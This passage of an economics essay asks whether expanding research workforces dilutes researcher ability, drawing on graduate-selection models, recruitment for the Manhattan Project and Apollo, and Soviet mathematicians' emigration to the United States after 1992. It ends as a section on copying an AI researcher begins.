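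The assumption about college is even stronger. In the model, general ability helps equally in research and in other graduate work, so it doesn't affect which one a graduate chooses. A graduate who was on the margin of going to college is therefore as likely to become a researcher as the most able graduate of the same year. But research jobs often require a further degree, and universities and laboratories select for general ability at that stage. If they select well, a large influx of weaker graduates may not reach research.

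Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of 48.9 per cent is so high because, in their model, the fall in graduates' average ability carries over to researchers. In the 2024 draft, researchers' share of the labour force rose by a factor of 2.3 and graduates' share by a factor of 3.5. If people became researchers strictly in order of research ability, only the growth in researchers' share would matter. Researchers' average ability would then fall by 31 per cent with a tail exponent of 2.2 and by 42 per cent with an exponent of 1.5.

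Selection into college may also have been weaker than in the model. If the most able people always go first, graduates' average general ability falls by 0.7 standard deviations as their share rises from 10.5 to 37 per cent. In Britain, where higher education grew even faster, Ichino and colleagues found that graduates' intelligence fell by only 0.13 standard deviations. The two figures are not directly comparable, because general ability in the model includes anything that raises a graduate's pay, and American colleges may have been more selective to begin with.

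As evidence of strong selection, Ekerdt and Wu cite studies that found a difference in ability of about two standard deviations between graduates and others, close to the 1.9 in their model. These studies test how strong selection was at one time, but they provide little evidence about the decline, because in the model the average ability of both groups falls between 1960 and 2017 while the gap between them hardly changes.

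Ekerdt and Wu support their model by comparing it with Carneiro and Lee (2011), who estimated that the college wage premium would have been around 30 per cent higher if graduates' average ability had not fallen between 1960 and 2000. The corresponding figure in the model is 32 per cent. But a premium 30 per cent higher implies a fall in ability of only 23 per cent (1 ÷ 1.3 is 0.77), if the premium is the ratio of graduates' pay to other workers' pay and pay per unit of ability would have been the same. If the premium means only the excess over other workers' pay, the fall is smaller still. The extra 17 years to 2017 would add to the fall, but it is hard to see how they could account for a halving of ability.

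The table below applies three possible falls in ability to a sixfold increase in researchers.

| Fall in average ability | Increase in effective input | Part of the fall in output per researcher due to ability | Effect on predicted long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23%, from the college premium | 4.6-fold | 15% | +17% |
| 31%, from a strict ranking with an exponent of 2.2 | 4.1-fold | 21% | +26% |
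| 50%, from Ekerdt and Wu's model | 3-fold | 39% | +63% |

The lower figures better fit the evidence on how colleges and research employers select people. Even in the last row, dilution accounts for less than half of the fall in output per researcher.

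## Crash programmes that took scientists from other work: the Manhattan Project and Apollo

The American research workforce grew over several decades, mainly because more people went to college. The Manhattan Project and Apollo had to produce an atomic bomb and a Moon landing within a few years. They could not wait for new graduates, so both relied heavily on people who already had jobs. Whether their success shows that a research workforce can multiply without getting weaker depends on who joined and what those people would otherwise have done.

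### The scientific minority

Most of the roughly 125,000 people usually counted as working on the Manhattan Project were not doing research but building or running the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state, which produced the uranium and plutonium. The figure comes from a once-secret personnel report described in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). The bomb existed only on paper in late 1942, and by June 1944 contractors employed 125,310 people. Wellerstein puts Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, at a couple of thousand people at most.

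Because workers kept leaving, the contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. In an average month, 20 per cent of the construction workers at Hanford left, and 17 per cent of those at Oak Ridge. Monthly turnover was only 6.6 per cent among the people who operated the Oak Ridge plants, and managers had fired a little over 40 per cent of those who left. Hiring quickly and then dismissing those who do poor work is one way to limit dilution. It suits jobs in which a supervisor can soon tell good work from bad, but a physicist's work may take months to judge.

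*Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official record of Los Alamos, reports that the first plan was for about 100 scientists and a somewhat larger total staff. By May 1945 the laboratory had 2,231 people, after doubling about every nine months, which implies roughly 330 people in April 1943. Scientists made up a shrinking share of the new employees, who also included technicians, machinists and clerks. Research output per employee could therefore have fallen even if every new scientist was as able as the first hundred.

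### Recruits whom the staff already knew

Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, spent the first three months of 1943 travelling the country to recruit scientists, *The Manhattan Project* recounts. Most of the people he wanted were already doing important war work and needed a compelling reason to move, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history. Security rules allowed recruiters to describe some of the work to scientists only. Many scientists found the problem interesting enough to accept life on an isolated mesa. Technicians and administrators, who knew only about the isolation, were the hardest to recruit at first.

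Some scientists arrived in existing teams. The first came from groups already working on neutrons under Oppenheimer at universities such as Minnesota, Wisconsin, Stanford and Purdue. The Wisconsin group brought two particle accelerators. A Princeton group under Robert Wilson went to Harvard to learn how to run the cyclotron there, then took it apart and shipped it to New Mexico. Hawkins and colleagues report that this equipment let research begin much earlier than it otherwise could have. The team members also knew how to work together, so the laboratory avoided some of the usual losses of a new organisation. Their universities lost the people and the equipment.

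Senior scientists were few and usually well known to someone at Los Alamos. When the physicist Niels Bohr arrived in December 1943, he found many of his former students there. From September 1943, staff could also help others get security clearance by vouching for their loyalty. People who have worked with a physicist for years can judge his ability far better than an examiner can, so the laboratory could recruit senior scientists quickly without being careless. Recruiting this way would still have missed able people whom nobody there knew.

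Many of the leading scientists were immigrants from countries such as Germany, Hungary and Italy. The historian Alan Carr, quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, believes the work would not have got done without its refugees and other outsiders. Hans Bethe, Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller, among others, had come to the United States before the laboratory existed. In the ranking model, they enlarged the pool from which American employers could choose. Los Alamos therefore benefited from European universities' earlier loss of these scientists.

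Britain gave up scientists more directly. In 1942, so many of its physicists were doing other urgent war work that the British bomb project covered only parts of the problem. From December 1943, Britain sent about twenty scientists to Los Alamos, including seven experimental nuclear physicists and five specialists in explosives. Hawkins and colleagues call this a sacrifice by Britain.

Scientists of high general ability could still lack skill in a subject that a project needed at short notice. The scientists at Los Alamos were mainly nuclear physicists, with little experience of the movement of fluids, which they needed to understand for the implosion bomb. In this design, explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the physicists' work on this was too formal and mathematical until the British consultant Geoffrey Taylor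 and the mathematician John von Neumann supplied simpler physical arguments.

### Young graduates and soldiers

Junior scientists and skilled technicians were much scarcer than senior scientists, because the laboratory needed so many of them. Its staff could not visit universities to recruit because of secrecy, so for several months it relied partly on M. H. Trytten of the National Roster of Scientific and Technical Personnel to make the visits. In November 1943 the army also offered soldiers who were about to graduate from its technical training programme.

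These soldiers joined the Special Engineer Detachment, a military unit for people with technical skills. By May 1945, 1,055 of the 2,231 people at Los Alamos belonged to the detachment, 1,109 were civilians, and most of the remaining 67 were presumably in the Women's Army Corps. Only 29 per cent of the detachment's soldiers had college degrees, and more of them worked as technicians than as scientists. The laboratory had been entirely civilian for its first five months, so at first the soldiers' arrival seems to have diluted the average quality of its staff.

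But a soldier was not necessarily a weaker recruit. In February 1944 the War Department stopped deferring military service for its own and its contractors' employees under 22. The army then drafted some highly trained young men from the laboratory and assigned them straight back to it in uniform. Other soldiers came from army units that would have made less use of their training. The Manhattan District, the army organisation in charge of the project, reported that it had individually selected more than 3,600 scientific and technical men by the first atomic attack on Japan. The draft thus let it search for talent among a large part of the country's young men.

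The evidence of weak recruits is better for the machine shops. In January 1945 the personnel director, C. D. Shane, asked permission to start more new employees above the minimum pay rate. He said that many of the soldiers in the shops were young and inexperienced, so he had to fill the responsible positions with highly skilled civilians. He was arguing for higher pay, which gave him a reason to emphasise the problem. If he was right, inexperienced recruits made the laboratory depend more on skilled ones, and it could not have expanded the shops with soldiers alone.

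The scientists were also young. In May 1945 the civilian scientists averaged 29.4 years old, compared with 31.3 for other civilians, and only one was over 58. The average for all scientists was probably lower, because these figures exclude soldiers. People in their twenties have short publication records, so the laboratory had less evidence of their ability than it had for senior physicists. If there was dilution among the scientists, it was most likely among these younger recruits.

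### How dilution moves to other employers

The Manhattan Project could often take people who were already doing well elsewhere, whereas most employers that want to grow quickly have to accept the next person willing to come. The Manhattan District was the first organisation to use a system of manpower priorities, under which the US Employment Service sent applicants to a particular employer before offering them any other job, and it later held the highest priority. It borrowed electricians from their employers for 90 days at a time. When it ran short of machinists and toolmakers, the War Manpower Commission forced other firms to release theirs, even when those firms protested that their own war work was urgent.

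The project also raised scientists' pay to persuade them to join. Some asked for more than the Manhattan District thought justified, and it agreed because it could not succeed without them. Employees of the project's research contractors, mostly universities, probably received larger rises than anyone else working on it.

A project with such advantages can grow without hiring weaker people. Suppose, for example, a country has ten fields with 100 researchers each. In every field, 10 people each produce 20 units of research a year and the other 90 each produce 4. A new project takes the 10 best people from one field and then grows tenfold by taking the 10 best from each of the others. The fields fill their 100 vacancies with newcomers who each produce 3 units a year.

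| | Researchers | Average output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fields, before the project | 1,000 | 5.6 | 5,600 |
| Ten fields, after filling the vacancies | 1,000 | 3.9 | 3,900 |
| Project, at full size | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Country, with the project at full size | 1,100 | 5.4 | 5,900 |

The project's average stays at 20 units as it grows from 10 people to 100, so its managers would see no dilution. But the country gains only 300 units, the same as if the project had hired the 100 newcomers itself, because the other fields produce 30 per cent less with the same number of people. If those fields cannot find replacements, as may happen in wartime, the country's total output does not rise.

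The project also cannot keep growing this way. Its 101st recruit would produce 4 units, because it has already taken everyone who produces 20. First claim on talent therefore postpones dilution while the project is small compared with the number of very able people in other fields. Los Alamos could recruit senior scientists from several countries, but it needed far more technicians and junior scientists, and soon turned to the army for them.

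In the example, a unit of research is equally valuable everywhere. But a government moves scientists to a project because it values the project's results more than their previous work. The move can be worthwhile even if total output stays the same, because the government gets more of the research it wants and less of other kinds.

### What other employers lost

Employers' protests over losing machinists are the most direct evidence that the Manhattan Project set back other work. The employers would have had little reason to object if they could have found equally good replacements. However, the protests concerned craftsmen rather than scientists, and they do not show how much work the other firms lost.

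Universities began losing scientists before Los Alamos opened. Many of its first scientists were on leave from a university and came from temporary jobs at other wartime laboratories. Bethe and the physicist Robert Bacher came from the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which was developing radar. Their colleague Isidor Rabi became a consultant to Los Alamos rather than moving there. The bomb project therefore took some of its scientists from other military research, which had already taken them from civilian science.

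Training suffered as well. After the war, Los Alamos organised lecture courses to help its younger staff catch up on studies they had missed. Hawkins and colleagues do not estimate how many people had fallen behind or for how long. Such a delay would not show up in the project's own results, but it could lower the output of university departments for several years.

Even within Los Alamos, urgent work took people from less urgent work. In its first year the laboratory explored a hydrogen bomb, and a group under E. A. Long built a machine to liquefy hydrogen and tested it in April 1944. The fission bomb then took more of the laboratory's effort, and Long's group moved to other problems. Long himself later ran the machine shops. The group moved partly because the laboratory was short of staff and partly because the hydrogen bomb had turned out to be much harder than expected.

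Some transfers probably took little away from other research. A drafted physicist who would otherwise have done routine army duties gave up no research by joining Los Alamos. In late 1944 the laboratory also began to work with a rocket group at the California Institute of Technology that had nearly finished its own research and was moving into production. The group already had weapons engineering experience and its own laboratories and test sites. The amount of research lost by transferring a scientist depends on what that person would have done next, so good timing can reduce the loss a great deal.

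Estimating how much other research these programmes displaced in total would require comparing fields that lost many scientists with similar fields that lost few. Counts of published papers would be a poor measure, because secrecy kept many wartime results out of the journals. A fall in nuclear physics publications, for example, would exaggerate the decline in nuclear physicists' research.

### Apollo and its contractors

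Apollo grew mainly through contractors. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* describes an early decision by NASA's leaders to rely on outside researchers and technicians. The figures for NASA's orders and contracts come from *The Program Management Concept*.

| | 1960 | Mid-1960s | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 10,000 | 36,000 (1966) | 3.6-fold |
| Contractors' employees on the programme | 36,500 | 376,700 (1965) | 10.3-fold |
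| Procurement actions | about 44,000 | almost 300,000 (1965) | 6.8-fold |

Much of NASA's own staff initially came from existing organisations that it absorbed. It took over the laboratories of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal research agency, and more than 5,000 civil servants from the army's rocket programme. At the end of 1960, the old aeronautics laboratories and the former army rocket centre in Alabama still employed 82 per cent of NASA's staff. These transfers gave NASA experienced engineers without adding any to the country's total.

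The growth in contractors' staff is even harder to interpret. If an aircraft company moved an engineer from a bomber to a Moon rocket, Apollo gained an employee although the company had hired nobody. If the company then hired a less experienced engineer for the bomber, the dilution occurred in military aviation. If the company had instead kept the experienced engineer on the bomber and assigned the recruit to Apollo, the headcount would have been the same, but the dilution would have occurred in Apollo.

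The totals also include technicians and factory workers, so they don't show how many people did research or how able they were. It would be more useful to compare engineers' qualifications and experience within the same firms before and after the firms took on Apollo work. The comparison would also have to include the firms' other projects, because weaker recruits may have gone to those.

In 1960 there were fewer than four contractor employees for every NASA employee, and by the middle of the decade there were more than ten. NASA therefore had to supervise far more outside work per person, and it hired General Electric to help. *Chariots for Apollo* describes an agreement that eventually called for almost a thousand people. More than half worked near the launch site in Florida, where they designed and assembled equipment for testing spacecraft on the ground. Others went to NASA centres and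 contractors' factories, where they helped check that the hardware was good enough.

The arrangement caused some friction. NASA's Apollo manager in Houston warned General Electric, in capital letters, to do nothing without an approved work order. But testing could protect the programme from poor work by weaker recruits, because inspectors could reject a faulty part before it went into a rocket. People who check other people's work have less time to design something new, so a programme can maintain the quality of its results while its output per person falls.

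Apollo should have affected other employers differently from the Manhattan Project, because nobody could force an engineer to leave a civilian firm in peacetime. NASA and its contractors had to attract people with pay or interesting work, and other firms could respond by offering more. If extra spending mainly raised the pay of existing staff, as Austan Goolsbee found for US research spending generally, some of the money bought no additional engineering.

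The period when Apollo shrank could be used to test whether the space programme had held back other industries by employing their best engineers. If it had, those industries should have improved as it released those engineers. NASA's history of the engineers who worked on Apollo dates the start of the decline in the agency's budget to the 1966 fiscal year, well before the first landing in 1969. Comparing industries before and after the decline would be difficult because the Vietnam War was changing the demand for engineers at the same time.

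### Why success says little about the staff

A successful bomb test or Moon landing is a poor measure of average ability, because either could have succeeded with somewhat weaker people, perhaps later or at greater expense. In the last weeks of the war, the supply of nuclear material limited the pace at Los Alamos more than research did, so better physicists could not have saved much time. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the first bomb for use in combat was ready within four days of the delivery of all its material.

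Both projects also had exceptional resources, which can hide a fall in researchers' ability. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and by 1945 Los Alamos could send a special plane anywhere in the United States to collect an urgent item. In a survey of its early resources, NASA (2023) counts $2.5 billion committed to building new facilities. Comparing the two projects with ones that had equal resources but failed would be more informative than comparing them with another success, since failures are less likely to become famous.

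Clear goals may have helped, but they did not make the research routine. Los Alamos had organised its work around a gun-type bomb, which would fire one piece of nuclear material into another. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that this design would not work with the plutonium from the new reactors. The laboratory then created two divisions to study implosion and recruited more scientists from other parts of the Manhattan Project. A less able staff might have struggled to change direction so quickly. The change is better evidence of ability than the project's final success, although it reflects the work of the leading scientists more than that of the last to join.

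Nobody measured what each person contributed, and pay is not a usable substitute. Los Alamos paid many scientists according to their degrees and the number of years since they had received them. Others kept their previous salaries, with an adjustment for academics, whose universities had paid them for only ten months a year. For most of the war, people earning more than $400 a month got almost no rises, and some technicians without degrees earned more than young scientists. An economist who inferred ability from these salaries, as Ekerdt and Wu do for modern researchers, would mostly measure age and previous employment.

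The official history cannot replace such measurements. David Hawkins, who wrote the volume on the war years, had been an administrator at the laboratory. He explained that an official record had to leave out many subjective matters, including the effects of personality. If his colleagues found the later recruits disappointing, he would have had little reason to record it.

Growth could also slow the work even when the recruits were good. During the first eight months at Los Alamos, the governing board, which included Oppenheimer, Bethe and Bacher, spent perhaps two-thirds of its time on matters such as housing, transport and salaries. In May 1943 housing was so short that the board itself decided who would get the last six apartments. Any estimate of what the newcomers added should account for this lost time, even though it does not imply that they were weak.

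High priority helps a programme recruit less when many others have it too. Los Alamos could recruit an able physicist from a radar laboratory because the government ranked the bomb higher. If all fields had tried to grow tenfold at once with the same priority, they would have competed for the same people, and most of the additional researchers would have had to come from outside research.

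## Strong entrants and fixed posts: Soviet mathematicians in the United States after 1992

The collapse of the Soviet Union let American universities recruit researchers who had been almost out of reach. The mathematicians who came had published much more than the average American mathematician, so lower-quality entrants cannot explain any losses that followed. The case shows what can happen when recruits are strong but posts are scarce, and it is also relevant to plans to expand research with copies of a capable AI model.

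### How Soviet mathematics grew apart

The economists Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), describe the long separation of Soviet mathematicians from their foreign colleagues. From 1922 the Soviet government controlled, with varying strictness, whether scientists could travel, write to foreigners or publish abroad. In 1936 a political campaign accused Nikolai Luzin, a Moscow mathematician, of saving his main results for foreign journals. Stalin spared his life, but Soviet mathematicians then began to publish almost entirely in Russian and in Soviet journals.

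American organisations had translated some of these journals since 1949, but few Americans seem to have read them. In January 1962, NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found it in 1959, and the translated journals had reported it in 1960 and 1961.

The two countries also specialised in different subjects, often because of a few influential teachers. In Moscow, Andrey Kolmogorov attracted gifted students such as Vladimir Arnold to probability and the mathematics of motion. Few Soviet mathematicians went into statistics, and one American mathematician with Soviet contacts thought this was because working with sensitive data was politically dangerous. In the late 1980s, Americans published about three times as many papers as Soviet mathematicians overall, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American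 one on integral equations and 0.06 in statistics.

Hardly anyone in either country expected the Soviet system to collapse, so mathematicians had not chosen their fields in preparation for it. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare American mathematicians who worked in the fields where Soviets specialised with those who worked in other fields.

### The people who came

Borjas and Doran count 12,224 Soviet mathematicians active before the collapse. Of these, 1,051 (about 9 per cent) emigrated, including 336 to the United States, 122 to Israel and 78 to Britain.

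| | Number | Average papers, 1978–91 | Median papers, 1978–91 | Average papers, 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 29,392 | 6.7 | 3 | 6.8 |
| Soviet émigrés to the United States | 336 | 17.8 | 13 | 27.2 |
| Soviet émigrés to other countries | 715 | 14.6 | 10 | 28.8 |
| Soviet mathematicians who stayed | 11,173 | 8.1 | 5 | 7.6 |

The table exaggerates the émigrés' lead, especially after 1992, because Borjas and Doran could identify émigrés only if they published after leaving, while the other groups include people who had stopped publishing. But the gap before 1992 is so large that the émigrés were very probably stronger than the average American mathematician. If earlier papers measure ability, adding the 336 émigrés raised average ability in American mathematics by about 2 per cent.

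The émigrés increased the number of mathematicians by only about 1 per cent, but they were concentrated in a few subjects. In the ten fields where Soviet mathematics had been relatively strongest, their papers came to equal about 12 per cent of those by other established authors. The figure stayed below 4 per cent in the ten fields where American mathematics had been relatively strongest.

### What happened to American mathematicians

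Borjas and Doran used the American Mathematical Society's records, which assign every paper to one of 63 fields, and matched them with citations and with a register of doctoral supervisors. For each American they calculated how closely the mix of fields in his or her earlier papers resembled the Soviet mix. One of their measures is the index of similarity,

D = 1 − ½ × Σ|a − s|

where a is the share of the American's papers in a given field, s is the share of Soviet papers in that field, and Σ means adding up over all the fields. D is 1 if the two mixes are identical and 0 if they have no field in common. Another measure is simply the correlation between the two sets of shares.

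They then estimated the equation

papers in a year = personal level + effect of the year + effect of experience + θ × overlap × T

where T is 0 before 1992 and 1 from then on. The personal level allows for lasting differences between mathematicians, and the effect of the year allows for changes common to all of them. θ is therefore the additional change in yearly output after 1992 for someone whose work overlapped completely with Soviet research, compared with someone whose work did not overlap at all.

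With the correlation as the measure of overlap, θ is −0.13 papers a year. For an American with complete overlap, this adds up to a loss of 2.2 papers over 17 years, or about a third of what the average American published. But few Americans came close to complete overlap. Among the ten who had published most, the highest correlation was 0.63, which implies a loss of about 1.4 papers. American thesis supervisors had an average correlation of 0.09, which implies a loss of about 3 per cent of average output.

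Complete overlap also reduced citations by about 20 a year. This fall is clear on all three measures of overlap that Borjas and Doran tried, while the fall in the number of papers is clear on only two. On the third, which gives more weight to the fields with the most Soviet papers, the fall in papers is small enough to be chance. The results changed little when Borjas and Doran allowed each field its own trend over time. The Americans did not recover later, since their losses in 2000–08 were generally at least as large as those in the 1990s.

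The most exposed quarter of American mathematicians, as measured by the index of similarity, published slightly more each year until 1990, after which their output fell sharply. They also wrote about 15 per cent fewer papers that ranked among the most cited tenth for their year, and 11 per cent fewer that ranked among the most cited twentieth. The estimates for the top 1 per cent are too uncertain to show a change.

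Young mathematicians were the most likely to give up research. After 1992, complete overlap raised the probability of publishing one's last paper in any given year by about 50 per cent. It tripled that probability for people in the first ten years of their careers, while the increase for more experienced people was small and could be due to chance.

Americans whose research interests resembled those of Soviet mathematicians also changed employers more often. Complete overlap in interests raised the probability of a move by 17 percentage points. Working at a university that later hired an émigré raised it by about 10 points for people who had first published after 1980, and had no effect on those who had first published earlier.

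Borjas and Doran add that people who left these universities went to institutions that published 91 per cent fewer papers. This figure is weaker evidence of displacement than it looks, because elite departments hired many of the émigrés and almost any move from an elite department is to a lower-ranked one. The largest departments published over 8,000 papers in 25 years, while those ranked around 200th published about 350. The calculation adjusts for the mathematician's own record but not for the rank of the first employer. Overlap with Soviet research had no clear effect on where movers went.

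The influx helped some doctoral students and harmed others. Students with an émigré supervisor later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. Students of an American supervisor whose work overlapped completely with Soviet research published about 0.4 fewer than students of one whose work had no overlap. Only 3 per cent of students had an émigré supervisor, so Borjas and Doran calculate that the average student was slightly worse off. Able students may have sought out the émigrés, which would explain some of the apparent benefit.

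### Total output

To see whether the émigrés enlarged American mathematics, Borjas and Doran estimated how many papers established Americans would have published without them. They projected each group's earlier pattern of output by age forward for 1992–99, and used the main equation with θ set to zero for 1992–2008.

| Papers a year | 1992–99, expected | 1992–99, actual | 1992–2008, expected | 1992–2008, actual |
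|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter of Americans | 5,062 | 4,015 | 3,880 | 3,351 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | 2,910 | 3,013 |
| Least exposed quarter | 901 | 1,253 | 757 | 1,035 |
| All established Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 | 7,548 | 7,399 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 | – | 432 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 | 7,548 | 7,831 |

The total number of papers was 2 per cent below expectation in the shorter period and 4 per cent above it in the longer one, and either difference could be chance. Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés roughly made up for the papers that Americans no longer wrote. Total citations were also 4 per cent higher than expected over the longer period, again within the margin of error.

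The amount of displacement is much less certain than the stable total suggests. In the first calculation, Americans lost 1.6 papers for every paper the émigrés published. In the second, they lost about one paper for every three the émigrés published, and that loss is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Both calculations also underestimated the output of the least exposed Americans by more than 25 per cent. Their output may have been hard to predict, or they may have gained posts and journal pages that the most exposed group lost. If they did gain these, comparing the two groups counts the same transfer twice, as a loss to one group and a gain to the other, and overstates the harm to American mathematicians as a whole.

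### Posts, journal pages and attention

Borjas and Doran think the Americans did learn from the newcomers. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had struggled with one problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, about it and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such questions. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. They think competition for a limited number of posts, journal pages and readers cancelled out the benefit of these ideas.

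The number of posts hardly changed. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates rose from 6,008 to 6,147 in mathematics departments that trained PhD students, but fell from 3,740 to 3,613 in the 82 highest-ranked departments. People from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13 per cent of new faculty in 1991–92. Unemployment among new mathematics PhDs reached 12 per cent in 1991. Harvard asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in American departments, and all of them refused.

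To see how this differs from dilution, suppose a field has 100 researchers, half producing 10 units a year and half producing 4. Ten more people then join.

| Entrants | Researchers | Total output | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 700 | 7.0 |
| Ten who produce 4 units, in new posts | 110 | 740 | 6.7 |
| Ten who produce 20 units, in new posts | 110 | 900 | 8.2 |
| Ten who produce 20 units, replacing people who produce 4 | 100 | 860 | 8.6 |
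| Ten who produce 20 units, replacing people who produce 10 | 100 | 800 | 8.0 |
| Ten who produce 20 units, in new posts, but journals print only 700 units | 110 | 700 | 6.4 |

Dilution occurs in the second row, where the entrants add little but the original researchers produce as much as before. When strong entrants take existing posts, the original researchers produce less as a group, and the field gains the difference between each entrant's output and that of the person who leaves. Tenure reduces this gain, because a university can let go of a promising young mathematician more easily than an unproductive older one. This fits the finding that exits rose mainly among the young.

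If a shortage of posts is the only limit, total output still rises whenever a stronger researcher takes a weaker one's post. The émigrés each published about 1.3 papers a year in the United States, compared with 0.4 for the average established American. That average includes many who had stopped publishing, so people in research posts publish more than 0.4, but the marginal ones who lost their posts probably published less than the émigrés. If total output really stayed the same, something other than the number of posts must have limited it. Limited journal space could have this effect, as in the last row, where average published output falls even though every entrant is better than every incumbent.

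Attention is a less visible limit. Leading mathematicians can read only so many papers, so a good paper that would once have found readers may go unread when better ones arrive. Like duplication, this lowers everyone's useful output, but people can compete for pages or readers even when their ideas differ.

Borjas and Doran looked for both kinds of competition by repeating their analysis in 26 countries. In the ten countries with the most mathematicians, people with Soviet-style interests lost more where more émigrés had arrived and where mathematicians published more in international journals. The loss was large in the United States, Britain and France. Japan received seven émigrés and China none, and neither country had a clear loss.

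Ten countries is a small sample, however, and there are exceptions. India received only eight émigrés but had nearly as large a loss as the United States. In Israel, where the émigrés equalled 12 per cent of existing mathematicians, the estimated loss was smaller than the American one and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When all 26 countries are included, the relation between the losses and the number of émigrés is much weaker.

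### Competitors and collaborators

Established researchers can avoid some of the competition by changing subject. Borjas and Doran, in *Cognitive Mobility*, found that American mathematicians moved away from the fields that had received many émigrés. If the émigrés' new ideas had influenced them more than the competition did, they should have moved towards those fields. Changing subject limits the damage to a career, but it requires learning a new field and leaves some existing expertise unused.

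*Which Peers Matter?*, by Borjas and Doran, examines the opposite case of the Soviet mathematicians who stayed behind when so many colleagues left. They found that mathematicians working on the same ideas competed strongly, but benefited from working directly with able colleagues. According to a VoxEU column on the study, collaboration could increase total output where researchers would otherwise compete for scarce resources.

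The American evidence partly supports this. Only 2.8 per cent of established Americans wrote a paper with an émigré, compared with 8 per cent of highly exposed mathematicians at the top 25 institutions. Highly exposed Americans who collaborated with an émigré wrote as many highly cited papers as before, while those who did not wrote fewer. The émigrés may have chosen the strongest partners, so collaboration may not have caused the whole difference.

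Borjas and Doran cite two studies in which Fabian Waldinger found a similar contrast after scientists' departures from Nazi Germany. Doctoral students suffered when leading scientists left, but the scientists' colleagues did not become less productive. A doctoral student depends on one supervisor, whereas a colleague in the same department may hardly work with the person who leaves.

### Larger teams and narrower specialists

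In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) used the same event to study how new knowledge affects the organisation of research. They excluded all papers with Soviet authors and compared the three fields of theoretical mathematics where Soviet research had been relatively strongest with the three where it had been weakest.

| Average authors per paper | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
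|---|---|---|
| Fields with strong Soviet research | 1.34 | 1.78 |
| Fields with weak Soviet research | 1.26 | 1.55 |

Teams grew by an estimated 8 per cent more in the Soviet fields, after allowing for differences between fields and years. Authors in those fields also became more specialised, with a 7 per cent larger fall in the number of subjects they published on. The burden of knowledge hypothesis predicts both changes.

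Harder competition for jobs could also have made people collaborate, for example to reduce the risk of having nothing to publish. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked at Japanese journals and found a similar increase there, although hardly any émigrés had gone to Japan. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), reports that the effect outside the United States was unrelated to the number of Soviet scholars in a country. Both results suggest that mathematicians were responding to Soviet ideas as well as to competition from Soviet rivals.

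Larger teams are evidence that ideas spread, but they are not in themselves a gain in output. If three people now write a paper that two would once have written, output per person has fallen. Borjas and Doran gave every co-author full credit for a paper, so longer author lists would have raised their paper counts, most of all in the Soviet fields. The number of distinct papers there may therefore have fallen more than they report.

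### Why other émigrés brought clearer gains

Close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers came to the United States in the 1990s (Ganguli 2014, *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge*). Ganguli (2015), in *Immigration and Ideas*, found that Americans cited Soviet-era papers more often after these immigrants arrived in their city and field. Citations to an immigrant's own earlier papers also rose after the move, compared with similar papers by others. The increase was largest for influential papers and for papers that American scientists could already have read, so reading an article seems to have been a poor substitute for meeting its author.

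The most striking evidence of gains comes from an earlier emigration, that of chemists who fled Nazi Germany. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger compared patents by American inventors in the émigrés' fields with those in the fields of other German chemists, and found a 31 per cent increase in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés mainly attracted new researchers to these fields and did not make existing inventors more productive.

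Their result is therefore closer to Borjas and Doran's than it first appears, since neither study found that incumbents gained much. The two cases differ in whether other people could join the field. A company that expects to sell a new chemical can pay for another chemist out of the profits, but a mathematics department cannot sell theorems, and federal funding for university research in mathematics fell slightly after inflation in the 1990s. Where the number of posts grows with new opportunities, strong entrants can add to the workforce and attract others to it.

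Unlike the chemistry sample, Borjas and Doran's totals include only the émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990. They therefore omit any young American who later entered mathematics because of the émigrés, although such newcomers accounted for most of the gain in chemistry. The poor job market for new PhDs makes a large gain of this kind unlikely in the early 1990s, but one could have come later. The émigrés' students were more productive than others, and many still had most of their careers ahead of them in 2008.

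More time does not help everyone, because academics who have stopped publishing rarely start again. A field could therefore benefit in the long run even if the displaced mathematicians never recovered.

The measure of output may also explain part of the difference. Patent offices have no fixed number of patents to grant, but journals have limited space, so the number of papers can stay the same while their quality improves. Citations partly correct for this, but reference lists are limited too. Borjas and Doran see a plausible but weak case that the émigrés replaced some American proofs with a slightly larger number of slightly more interesting ones. They also warn that a proof nobody published might have led to a more important one, which no count of papers or citations can measure.

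## The argument that copying an AI researcher avoids the decline

Only 336 Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States, and American universities had no way of getting another thousand like them. An AI company that had trained a model as able as a leading researcher could run as many copies as it had computers for, because running a copy, unlike hiring a person, leaves just as many available. Each copy would be as able as the first, so the company could enlarge its research workforce a hundredfold without a fall in average ability.

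### Ava and her copies

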